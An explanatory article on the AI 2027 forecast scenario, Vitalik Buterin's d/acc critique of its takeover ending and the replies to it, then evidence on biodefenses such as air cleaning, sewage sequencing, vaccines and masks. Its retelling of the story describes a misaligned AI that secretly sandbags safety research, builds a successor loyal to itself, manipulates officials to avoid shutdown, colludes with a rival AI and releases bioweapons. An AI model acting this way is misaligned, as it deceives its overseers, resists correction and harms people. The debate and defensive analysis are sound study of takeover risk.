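# Would improving human defenses stop an AI takeover? The d/acc critique of AI 2027 and the replies to it

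## What happens in AI 2027, and what is d/acc?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* tells a story forecasting how superhuman artificial intelligence might arrive and what it might do. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published it on 3 April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI that its makers wrongly trust gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. In the other, the makers slow down and humans stay in charge. In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that human defenses barely improve in the story while the AI's powers grow enormously. The debate that followed was still going on in November 2026.

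Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter AI scenario in 2021, in which he correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; the Harvard student Romeo Dean; and the blogger Alexander, who rewrote the group's material to make it readable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described his part in the project as part-time volunteering. The group wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each step what would most plausibly come next, then scrapped the result and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the deadly "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown" ending because they also wanted a more hopeful course of events from roughly the same premises.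 They recommend neither as a plan.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. This can happen without anyone noticing, because developers train a modern AI, a large neural network, on examples and rewards instead of writing goals into it. They have no reliable way to look inside and check which goals it has learned. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A takeover happens when AI systems gain control over the world and people can no longer regain it. Killing people is a separate step. In AI 2027, humans lose their last real chance of control around the end of 2027, about two and a half years before the AIs attack.

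### The race ending

The leading American AI company in AI 2027 is the fictional OpenBrain. Its rivals, including the fictional Chinese leader DeepCent, are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's main strategy is to use AI to speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI's help yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

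Each jump comes with a new model. China steals Agent-2's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in February 2027, which keeps DeepCent competitive. Agent-3, which follows in March, writes code better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Its reasoning takes the form of long lists of numbers instead of English, so its overseers can no longer simply read it.

Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, is better at AI research than any human, and it is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and its trainers could tell honest answers from merely convincing ones only in a narrow range of checkable subjects. This leaves it with drives to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and with almost no concern for human preferences. It secretly underperforms on the safety research that might expose it. OpenBrain's safety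 team sees signs of this. When the team adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety tasks, as if the undisturbed model had been sabotaging its work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press in October, a joint committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

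Agent-4 then designs its own successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain believes Agent-5 will follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 has built it with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It gains influence through ordinary lobbying and office politics, which it does extremely well. AI 2027 deliberately does not rely on hypnotic powers of persuasion, and its authors maintain that the plot would hold even if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup now, but it waits because humans could probably still shut it down.

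In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, recognizes what Agent-5 is doing, and the two make a deal against human interests. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both nations but actually serves the goals of the two AIs, and no rival AI remains to oppose it.

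Consensus-1 waits longer to attack than humans would expect, because gaining more power makes success more certain. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and much of the ocean, and for about three months it spreads around human settlements. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities. They infect almost everyone without causing symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

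The slowdown ending branches off at the committee's decision. OpenBrain returns to a less capable model and builds its next systems so that humans can follow their reasoning. Humans remain in control, and by 2030 the outcome is close to utopia from the American point of view.

### Technology and defenses in the story

The text mentions protective measures in passing, most of them at AI companies or in the armed forces.

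| Date | AI and other technology | Human defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to mid-2026 | Agent-1 is a good hacker and could help terrorists design bioweapons | OpenBrain trains it to refuse such requests and raises company security to a level meant to stop criminal gangs, but not states |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can run at once | China steals the weights in under two hours; its own main data center, cut off from outside networks, withstands American cyberattacks |
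| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini, after extra training on public data, can guide amateurs to a bioweapon | The model stays on OpenBrain's servers, where it resists users' attempts to get around its rules |
| August 2027 | AI research at OpenBrain runs 25 times faster than humans could manage alone | Officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centers and sketch an arms control treaty |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses all human AI researchers | Agent-4 itself runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, while copies of the weaker Agent-3 check its code |
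| 2028 | New medicines appear every week | Drug approval remains slow; the US military adopts weapons that Agent-5 designs |
| 2029 | Cures exist for most diseases; insect-sized drones can poison soldiers unnoticed | Bird-sized drones hunt the insect-sized ones, and new interceptors shoot down missiles |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 attacks with biological weapons | A few people have bunkers or are at sea in submarines |

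Defense works at least once in the story. China seals off its data center, and the American cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft do no serious immediate damage. But this conflict is between two states, before either has a superintelligence. From 2028 on, the new defensive weapons come from the same AIs that people would need protection against. The danger of bioweapons comes up in the story as early as late 2025, but the main text describes no public program to clean indoor air, watch for new pathogens or prepare vaccines.

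Civilian technology meanwhile advances rapidly. According to Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the scenario's infographic shows cancer and aging cured and mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) available by 2029, even in the race ending. By 2030 it lists nanobots and Dyson swarms (vast rings of solar collectors around the sun) as emerging technologies.

### How firm the dates are

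*AI 2027* presents its timeline as uncertain. It compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war, and treats its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest because that part mostly extends existing trends. After that, it says, AI's progress from matching a research engineer to outdoing humans at everything could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. A note added to the scenario in November 2025 clarified that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for human-level general AI, while their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which the story has in March 2027, was 2030. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that a specific forecast is less likely to come true than a vague one, but lets people work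 through what would happen.

The group first moved its forecast dates later, then partly reversed the change. A July 2025 update made the median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. The group now tracks a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An update in mid-2026 moved the dates slightly earlier again. These later forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

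In that mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project explained its preferred method with a simple calculation. It defined *u* as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumed that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current *u* of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a *u* of 20 for an automated coder. On those guesses, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A study by the evaluation group METR put the speed-up at between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while a survey of Anthropic staff put it at 4. With the other guesses unchanged, starting at 1.2 gives about 33 months and starting at 4 gives about 13.

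The group also graded the scenario against events. It estimated that by mid-2026 AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It judged the section on early 2026, in which AI automates much of coding, to be very accurate. In the next section, China's government merges the country's AI efforts into one, which had not happened. The scenario's six-month gap between the best Chinese and American models looked about right, since the real gap was seven months by one measure. Company security was worse than in the scenario, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was safe against its own AI agents. The largest error was about how much the public cares about AI, although the group suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

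This is a good record for such a specific forecast, but it covers only the years its authors considered easiest to predict. As of December 2026, Agent-4's deception, the deal between the two AIs and the attack are all still in the future, so the record is little direct evidence for them. It does make the speed of the story harder to dismiss, and speed matters a great deal to whether defenses could be ready in time.

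### Vitalik Buterin and d/acc

In November 2023 Buterin, who created Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism*, a long reply to a manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called for faster technological progress in every field. Buterin agreed that technology brings huge benefits and that delaying it does harm. He made an exception for AI, which he saw as a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and, in the worst case, wipe them out. He was just as wary of plans to prevent this by giving a small group extreme and opaque power and trusting it to act well. His alternative was d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy or "differential". It means speeding up the technologies that help people protect themselves, ahead of those that make attacks easier.

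He sorted these technologies into four fields. Physical defense includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. Biodefense covers air filtering, early detection of outbreaks and fast vaccines. Cyber defense protects computers and networks, where it is usually easy to agree on who the attacker is. "Info defense" deals with lies and manipulation, where people often disagree about who the attacker is. In every field he prefers tools that work without a central authority, because the authority may turn out to be the threat. Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), describes the aim as safety that does not depend on "the good guys (or good AIs)" being in charge. In the same essay, he said the criticism of d/acc he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who told him that his program might suit a world with fifty years to prepare, but that superintelligence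 could be only about six years away. He conceded that building defenses might not be enough in that case. He discussed legal liability for AI harms and, if stronger measures proved necessary, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

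## What exactly does Buterin object to?

Buterin objects to the last part of AI 2027's race ending, in which Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone and faces almost no obstacles. Most critics of AI 2027 attack its speed. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but in *My response to AI 2027* he accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument and asks what else would be true in a world that moved so fast. He also leaves aside whether a superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default.

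Granting AI 2027's pace of progress helps Buterin's case. He admits that many of the protections he has in mind, such as sensors that pick up unknown viruses, would be hard to install across a whole society in a few years, but in AI 2027 the same few years produce a cure for aging. He argues that we shouldn't assume miracles for the attacker while assuming that today's slow bureaucracy still holds back the defender. He similarly argues that if superintelligent AI cannot write code without dangerous flaws, it is probably less powerful than AI 2027 assumes.

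In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI and the technology it invents advance about as fast as AI 2027 describes.
2. Progress that fast improves defenses as well as weapons, provided that people or AIs outside the leading AI's control can use it.
3. With the improved defenses in place, a surprise attack with engineered diseases would probably fail at least in part.
4. The leading AI cannot get around the defenses by commanding the forces that run them, hacking them all at once or talking people out of having them.
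5. Therefore a clean victory for the leading AI, meaning a takeover that succeeds at once against no effective resistance, is unlikely.

Buterin does not lay out the argument in this form, and he leaves the proviso about who can use the technology mostly implicit. The argument also works only if no other weapon is better than disease at killing everyone suddenly. He names two that his medical defenses would not stop: mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules) and killer drones the size of mosquitoes. He thinks neither could defeat humanity as abruptly as the plague in the story, but he relies on intuition and gives no detailed argument.

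### Would humans win?

Some passages in the essay could give the impression that Buterin expects humans to beat a hostile superintelligence. He writes that by mid-2030 people ought to have a wearable device that prints and injects medicines, protecting the wearer even from arbitrary infections and poisons. He also expects computer security to eventually strongly favor the defender.

His stated conclusion is much more modest. Even with all his countermeasures, he says, the result would be far from a clean victory for humans too, and "a full-on AI bio-war would still be extremely dangerous". Humans could still lose a long war, or survive only in scattered groups. He aims for a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail, because he thinks this could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

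Most of the AI 2027 team's replies to Buterin are forum comments by Kokotajlo. The day after the essay appeared, Kokotajlo reposted it on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and commented on individual passages. His comments are quick and informal, and some add events that the scenario never described.

Kokotajlo partly concedes the point about the bioweapon. He suspects that real events would be much less tidy than the story, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save words, and he can imagine a messy war instead of one decisive strike. He still finds the outlook grim, because by that stage both the company that built the AI and the American government trust it, and he thinks it is more capable than its human opponents and in a stronger position. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how much it would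 help humans if the AI could not win cleanly. If the AI wins a messy war, humans have gained little, unless the prospect of such a war deters it from attacking.

### Is the story inconsistent?

Buterin also objects that in AI 2027, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they are. He calls this "incompatible" with the inventions in the scenario's own infographic, such as the cure for aging.

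The charge as it stands fails logically. A technology can exist without most people controlling it. Nuclear weapons are more than eighty years old, and most countries have none. People can also benefit from a technology without having any say in how it develops. A patient can take a drug every day without being able to make it or get the manufacturer to produce a different one. A cure for aging in 2029 would show that someone, possibly only the AI, can do extraordinary things with the human body.

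Buterin's argument yields a contradiction only if some person, government or AI outside the leader's control has the new technology, or can copy it, and is free to use it for defense. He comes closest to saying this when he writes that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. But in the race ending there is no independent second AI by then, because Consensus-1 has replaced both the American and the Chinese systems. Kokotajlo sees no contradiction because he pictures the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent doing almost all the inventing.

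The published story supports him only in part. The AI Futures Project writes that by late 2029 everyone knows the AIs would completely overpower humans if they turned on them, and most humans would not even resist. That fits a world in which the AIs hand out cures and keep control of the technology behind them. The story is much less clear about what became of the other companies building AI in 2027. In the slowdown ending, the president effectively shuts down the five trailing American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The race ending describes no such event. Kokotajlo acknowledges this and says he imagines the leading companies absorbing, allying with or crushing their competitors during 2028.

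Buterin has therefore found a serious gap in the story rather than a contradiction. The ending depends on two cooperating AIs controlling nearly all advanced technology, and AI 2027 leaves out much of how they came to control it. Anyone who finds this concentration of control unlikely has good reason to doubt the ending.

### The three preconditions

Buterin does not claim that better technology would be enough. Protecting more than a small community of hobbyists, he writes, rests on three preconditions:

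- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, including protection against disease and drones, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack the defenses of all the other countries, cities or security zones and disable them immediately.
- Consensus-1 does not control the information people see so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defense.

If any of these fails, the equipment becomes useless in a different way. Suppose a city could install air filters and virus sensors in every public building. If Consensus-1 runs the health service and the police, it can ignore the sensors' alarms and send drones after the survivors. If the city's own people are in charge but their software is easy to hack, Consensus-1 can stop the fans and make the sensors report clean air. If it has convinced voters that the filters and sensors are pointless, or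 that only criminals want them, the city never buys them.

The case is more fragile because it needs all three preconditions to hold at once. If each had, purely for illustration, a 70 percent chance of holding, and they were independent, all three would hold about 34 percent of the time. They are probably not independent, because an AI that is very good at persuading officials could also get them to hand over control of the police and the security software. If the three always held or failed together, the chance that all hold would be 70 percent, but a single strength of the AI could then make all three fail.

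Buterin thinks the outcome for local control is uncertain. Governments might get lazy and all depend on Palantir, an American data analysis company, or they might choose systems that combine local development with open-source technology. Pessimists often treat the other two preconditions as hopeless, and he spends much of the essay arguing against that view.

In the race ending, people have largely lost local control and the will to resist before the attack comes. In 2028, American commanders set aside their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces. By 2030, Consensus-1 has captured government and the media, and most people would rather enjoy its entertainment than worry about it. Hacking plays a much smaller part, because people have already given Consensus-1 the systems it would otherwise need to break into. The two sides are also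 closer on cybersecurity than they first appear, since the AI Futures Project, in a footnote to the slowdown ending, cites an older theory paper as predicting that progress in AI will eventually favor cyberdefense.

Whether defenses work in 2030 depends on who commands the police, writes the software and has the public's trust in 2027 and 2028. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to show how those years could go differently by writing his own version of the scenario. He suggested a page on technologies people can start work on today, a page on the point where events diverge from AI 2027, and one to three pages on what follows, up to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who would build the tools that protect people from manipulation, because nobody would have the technical ability before 2028, and by then Agent-5 might already be undermining whoever tried.

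Kokotajlo also doubts that the three preconditions are sufficient. He agrees that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning in a single strike, but doesn't think they would stop it from winning a war. He points out that even if no superintelligence could hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones produced in both the US and China.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden, replying to Kokotajlo, thought Buterin's precondition about local security was meant to deal with this. If local authorities ran physical security, there might be no single military under Consensus-1's control, even inside the US. Finnveden doubted that AI police forces could compete with a national AI military. He suggested that the government might instead buy AI for different military units from different companies, though he worried that all these AIs could be misaligned and work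 together. On this reading, the precondition demands far more than independent police and health departments, because it also requires dividing control of the army.

### Dominance as a "knob"

Buterin thinks AI 2027 takes for granted that the leading AI will be powerful enough to eliminate everyone else, leaving people able to influence only whether it is benevolent. He calls its power "a knob whose position is very much up for debate" and writes that people can act to turn it.

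The overall risk of a successful AI takeover is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the probability that the leading AI is misaligned and attempts a takeover, and *q* is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If *q* is always 1, only lowering *p* can reduce the risk. But if, for example, *p* is 0.2 and better defenses lower *q* from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 percent without any progress on alignment.

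Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic specifically when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he distrusts plans to help a well-meaning company or country win the race. Such a plan might lower *p*, if the winner uses its lead to work on safety, but it raises *q* and removes the countermeasures people would need if the winning AI turned out to be misaligned. Spreading the technology more widely could lower *q* but raise *p*, since it leaves the leader less time for safety work and gives more people dangerous abilities. The benefit of lowering *q* therefore depends on how much *p* rises as a result.

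AI 2027 already treats an AI's dominance over humans as a matter of degree. When Agent-5 puts off a coup at the end of 2027, humans still have the advantage in physical capabilities, including nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project adds that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, since it would lose very little by starting to colonize space a few years later. Two years later, humans have lost their advantage. The open question is whether people could keep the AI's dominance from growing.

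They also accept that the size of the lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose to it. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, as long as at least one of them had an aligned AI, which he thinks unlikely. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race, in which two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 one month behind OpenBrain.

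In November 2026, Buterin was still objecting to plans that depend on one side's lead. He wrote *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) in reply to Scott Alexander, who had argued against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that worried employees should quit AI companies and warn the world. Alexander wanted to keep open a plan in which the companies that take alignment most seriously would build as long a lead as possible, use that time to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful competitors caught up. Buterin found this plan far more thoughtful than openly nationalistic calls to win the race, but thought the two were almost the same in practice.

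### What he does not dispute

Buterin writes that superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in thirty, so his objections are not an argument for building it sooner. He still supports regulation that makes AI companies more transparent, and alignment research that doesn't end up making AI more capable. His policy proposals differ from mainstream AI safety thinking mainly on openness and the race with China.

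Buterin calls his arguments speculative and warns against acting as though they, or the details of AI 2027, were nearly certain. In *Contra Scott on SURA* he rated his confidence in everything he had written as "medium" and said that anyone more confident about where the world is going is crazy.

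## Could clean air, early detection and faster vaccines stop an engineered pandemic?

Buterin's case that an attack with engineered diseases would at least partly fail starts from the average number of people each infected person infects. Epidemiologists call this average R0 when nobody is immune and nobody does anything to stop the spread, and usually R once precautions have lowered it. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the one before, so the outbreak eventually ends. With an R of 2, 100 cases lead to 200 more, then 400, then 800. With an R of 0.5, they lead to 50, then 25, then about 12, and the outbreak dies out after roughly 200 cases in all.

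In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin guesses that better air (filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet lamps) could cut transmission fourfold. He guesses at a further threefold cut if infected people learn immediately that they need to quarantine, and a 1.5-fold cut from stronger immune defenses in the nose and lungs. Each measure acts on the transmission that the others leave, so the effects multiply to an 18-fold cut, within his overall range of 10 to 20.

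Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of roughly 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would bring R to between 0.7 and 1, so Buterin's claim that even measles would stop spreading just about holds. A tenfold cut, the low end of his range, would leave R between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading.

### What if only some people adopt the measures?

Those figures assume that everyone is covered. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor of *k* but covers only a share *a* of people or places, it leaves 1 − *a* + *a*/*k* of the transmission. For example, clean air in half of all places leaves 1 − 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5 percent. The table uses the same share for all three measures. It assumes that people mix at random and that each measure is adopted independently of the others.

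| Adoption of each measure | Combined cut | R if R0 is 15 | R if R0 is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18x | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 11x | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 5.1x | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.9x | 5.2 | 1.0 |

R drops below 1 only when about 97 percent of people adopt the precautions if the disease is as contagious as measles, with an R0 of 15, but slightly more than half is enough if the R0 is 3, roughly that of the original COVID virus. Real populations would probably do worse than the table suggests, because people who refuse one precaution tend to refuse others and to spend time together. The measles-like disease would spread at its full R0 of 15 in a group that refused every precaution and met only its own members.

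Even so, lowering R to near 1 helps a lot. In the simplest epidemic model, a disease with an R of 1.4 eventually infects about half the population, while one with an R of 5.2 infects more than 99 percent. The disease with the lower R also spreads far more slowly. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 people and each round of infections takes a week. New infections reach 3 million a week after about four weeks if R is 15, six weeks if R is 5.2, and 31 weeks if R is 1.4. Defenses that fail to stop a disease could still give people months to find a treatment.

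### Does cleaner air prevent infections?

The fourfold cut from cleaner air is the largest of Buterin's three numbers, but the best trials so far do not support it. High-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill airborne viruses very well in laboratories, but the results have been disappointing in buildings where people live.

The largest trial of portable HEPA filters in care homes ran in England between 2021 and 2024, with 91 homes and 1,158 residents. Researchers randomly chose 47 homes to receive filters for one winter, with up to five in shared areas and one each in the bedrooms of up to 16 residents. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* reported in July 2026 that the filters made no difference to respiratory infections, hospital admissions or staff sickness. The researchers did not measure air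 quality, so they can't tell whether the filters failed to clean the air or infections spread in other ways.

Air-quality scientists think the filters were too weak and often switched off. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports separate calculations by Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech that the filters cleaned a room's air only once or twice an hour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five times. The trial counted a home as compliant if it ran the filters at least 20 percent of the time. Staff mostly used the quietest setting, and one resident kept turning off the nearest filter to save electricity.

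A rough calculation supports the critics. Suppose that ventilation, settling and natural decay already remove virus from a room's air at the equivalent of two air changes an hour. The amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the total removal rate, so a filter that adds 1.5 changes an hour reduces it by 43 percent while running. If the filter runs a fifth of the time, the average reduction is about 9 percent, which would be easy to miss in a trial. A fourfold reduction would take six extra air changes an hour, day and night.

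Ultraviolet light did slightly better in a trial in four South Australian care homes. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), divided each home into two zones and ran the lamps in one zone at a time, swapping every six weeks. Over 110 weeks they counted 248 infections with the lamps off and 227 with them on. The infection rate was 9 percent lower with the lamps on, but the margin of error ran from 23 percent lower to 9 percent higher. The trial ran much longer than planned, so after it had begun the team added another analysis, which found 12 percent fewer infections per week with the lamps on.

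The lamps were in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms but not in bedrooms, and they treated air as it circulated past them. The trial therefore provides little evidence about far-UVC, a shorter-wavelength ultraviolet light meant to be safe enough to shine directly on people and disinfect a whole room. It also had too few homes to detect small effects reliably, because it was designed to detect a 50 percent reduction. But it does rule out the 75 percent reduction Buterin needs for lamps in shared areas alone.

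Buterin's fourfold cut in transmission also requires at least three-quarters of infections to pass through treated air, however good the equipment is. If 40 percent happen at very close range, by touch or in untreated rooms, perfectly clean air everywhere else would cut transmission only 2.5-fold. If air cleaning achieved only the 9 percent reduction seen in Australia, but everyone adopted his other two measures and they worked fully, a disease with an R0 of 15 would still have an R of about 3.

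### Could a disease infect almost everyone unnoticed?

In AI 2027, the attack works because the diseases infect nearly everyone before causing symptoms. Buterin replies that sensors would detect an unfamiliar virus long before then. This part of his case is much better supported.

Most disease tests look for a known genetic sequence, so they can miss a new one. In *Metagenomics*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, gives the example of Clade Ib, a new strain of mpox. The outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and the first validated test for it was published that August. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample.

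A network of American laboratories now does this every week with sewage from 30 sites in 10 states, according to CIDRAP. In September 2025 it found measles in sewage from a treatment plant near Chicago that serves more than a million people. Poretsky (2026) reports that 43 of more than 900 million genetic fragments matched the virus, and that further analysis linked them to a confirmed infection. By March 2026 the network had found measles 21 times. SecureBio (2026), which helps run it, cautions that nobody knows how many cases the network has missed.

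Finding one infected person in a million took luck as well as skill. Only about one in 10,000 of the sequences in the network's sewage data comes from a human virus, according to SecureBio's *New preprint*, and a particular virus can be far rarer. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, combined 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies with infection records. It estimated that when 1 percent of people catch COVID in a week, about one sequence in 4 million comes from the virus under the best study's conditions, and about one in 2.6 billion under the worst. Adding probes that capture known respiratory viruses cut the yearly cost of detection by a factor of 24 to 29, but they may make the system worse at finding something new.

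How early monitoring could detect an outbreak depends on how much is spent on it. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity program of the funder Open Philanthropy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that by the end of that year, sewage sequencing should be able to detect a new disease before 1 percent of people had caught it. He called that "not very good". Detecting it ten times earlier takes roughly ten times as much sequencing. SecureBio's detection team has guessed that a system costing about $1.5 million a year could catch a genetically engineered virus before one person in 500 in the monitored areas had been infected, if people shed it into sewage as they do the COVID virus. For respiratory diseases, SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* suggests that pooled nasal swabs could detect an outbreak earlier than sewage sequencing for the same money.

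The speed of detection matters as much as its sensitivity. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the wait between taking a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. Suppose a disease has reached one person in 1,000 when someone takes the sample. If infections multiply fifteenfold each week, the disease will have reached more than a fifth of the population after 14 days, but only about 0.3 percent after three. If clean air and other measures have slowed the spread so that infections multiply by only 1.4 each week, they will only double in 14 days.

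AI 2027's diseases would be very hard to hide if a large sequencing network were running and people acted on its results. The present network is far too small, and SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take much more money. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed spending up to $100 million a year on a national system. An attacker would also look for gaps in the network. In a world like AI 2027's, the network may have another weakness. SecureBio already uses frontier AI models for the first review of suspicious sequences, which has cut human experts' work by about 80 percent, and a misaligned model doing that review could dismiss sequences from a real engineered pathogen.

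Buterin's threefold cut also requires telling particular people that they are infected, not just detecting the disease in their city. Quarantine has to prevent two-thirds of the infections that each infected person would otherwise cause. People would need to learn of an infection before their most contagious days and then keep away from everyone, including their families. Sewage monitoring can't identify who is infected, and testing an individual for an unknown virus within hours would require far cheaper and faster sequencing than today's. Once a monitoring network had identified the virus, people could use ordinary tests, but someone would have to design and manufacture them first.

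### How quickly could medicine catch up?

The first COVID vaccines took almost a year. Governments and CEPI, an international vaccine funder, have since set a goal of 100 days. Snyder-Beattie thinks that is still far too slow without other protection, and points out that the Omicron variant infected about 80 percent of China's population within six weeks. In the example outbreak, which starts with 100 people, an R of 1.4 would lead to about 11,000 new infections per week by day 100. With an R of 5.2, nearly everyone would have been infected by then.

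Laboratory-made antibodies protect people immediately, without an immune response, but they also took months to become available in 2020. Eli Lilly gave its first COVID antibody to a patient in June, and American regulators authorized it in November. New antiviral drugs and antibiotics usually take longer.

The inventions in AI 2027 would shorten these times. If AI can design new medicines every week in 2028, it could presumably design a vaccine within days of getting a virus's genome. Buterin imagines an automatic process that responds to a newly discovered pathogen by producing instructions for adjusting people's immune systems, with small local factories making whatever is needed. People would still have to trust the product enough to take it, and an attacker as capable as the AI designing the vaccine would choose diseases that are hard to vaccinate against. Developers have failed to make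 an HIV vaccine for forty years because the virus infects the immune cells that a vaccine needs.

Snyder-Beattie still suspects that medicine favors the defender in the very long run, an idea he calls the "wrench hypothesis". Anything that copies itself must take in molecules from its surroundings and contain delicate machinery to process them, so there should always be some molecule that jams the machinery, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Once the attacker has committed to a design, the defender can study it and make ten different molecules to jam it. He presents this as speculation, and he doesn't expect the technology within two or three years at the present pace.

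### Can masks and sealed buildings protect people in the meantime?

Because medicine is slow, Snyder-Beattie's plan relies mainly on simple physical barriers that would work against almost any germ. His "four pillars" are masks, protected buildings, detection and medical treatment. He admits that stockpiling a vaccine can cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making the disease it protects against, but he thinks this comparison is misleading because defenders can also use barriers. If an attacker and a defender can both release substances into a box with one person inside, he expects the attacker to win. But if there are ten people in ten connected boxes and the attacker can reach only the first, the defender can save the others by building a wall.

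The cheapest barrier is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask. It blocks about 99 percent of particles, lasts 20 years in storage and can go six months without new filters. If both people in a conversation wear one that also filters the air they breathe out, each person's exposure falls by a factor of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks the price could fall from about $50 to $10, so that masks for 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million.

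Masks this good would protect their wearers far more than all of Buterin's measures combined, but they have a similar problem with adoption. If some people always wear one and others never do, the disease effectively spreads only among those who don't. With an R0 of 15, R is then 15 times the share of people without masks, so it is 1.5 when 90 percent wear them and falls below 1 only when more than 93 percent do. People also have to know there is a reason to wear a mask, whereas filters and lamps work against a disease nobody has noticed.

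Snyder-Beattie suggests protecting buildings by blowing in filtered air, so that unfiltered air can't leak in through the cracks. Laboratories already keep mice without working immune systems alive this way. About 60 percent of American houses have heating fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, and he thinks people could improvise the filters from home insulation. He also suggests glycol vapors, the mist in theater fog machines, which he estimates could cut airborne germs about thirtyfold in a normally ventilated room. He thinks ultraviolet lamps belong in a longer-term plan, because he doubts they could be installed everywhere within two years.

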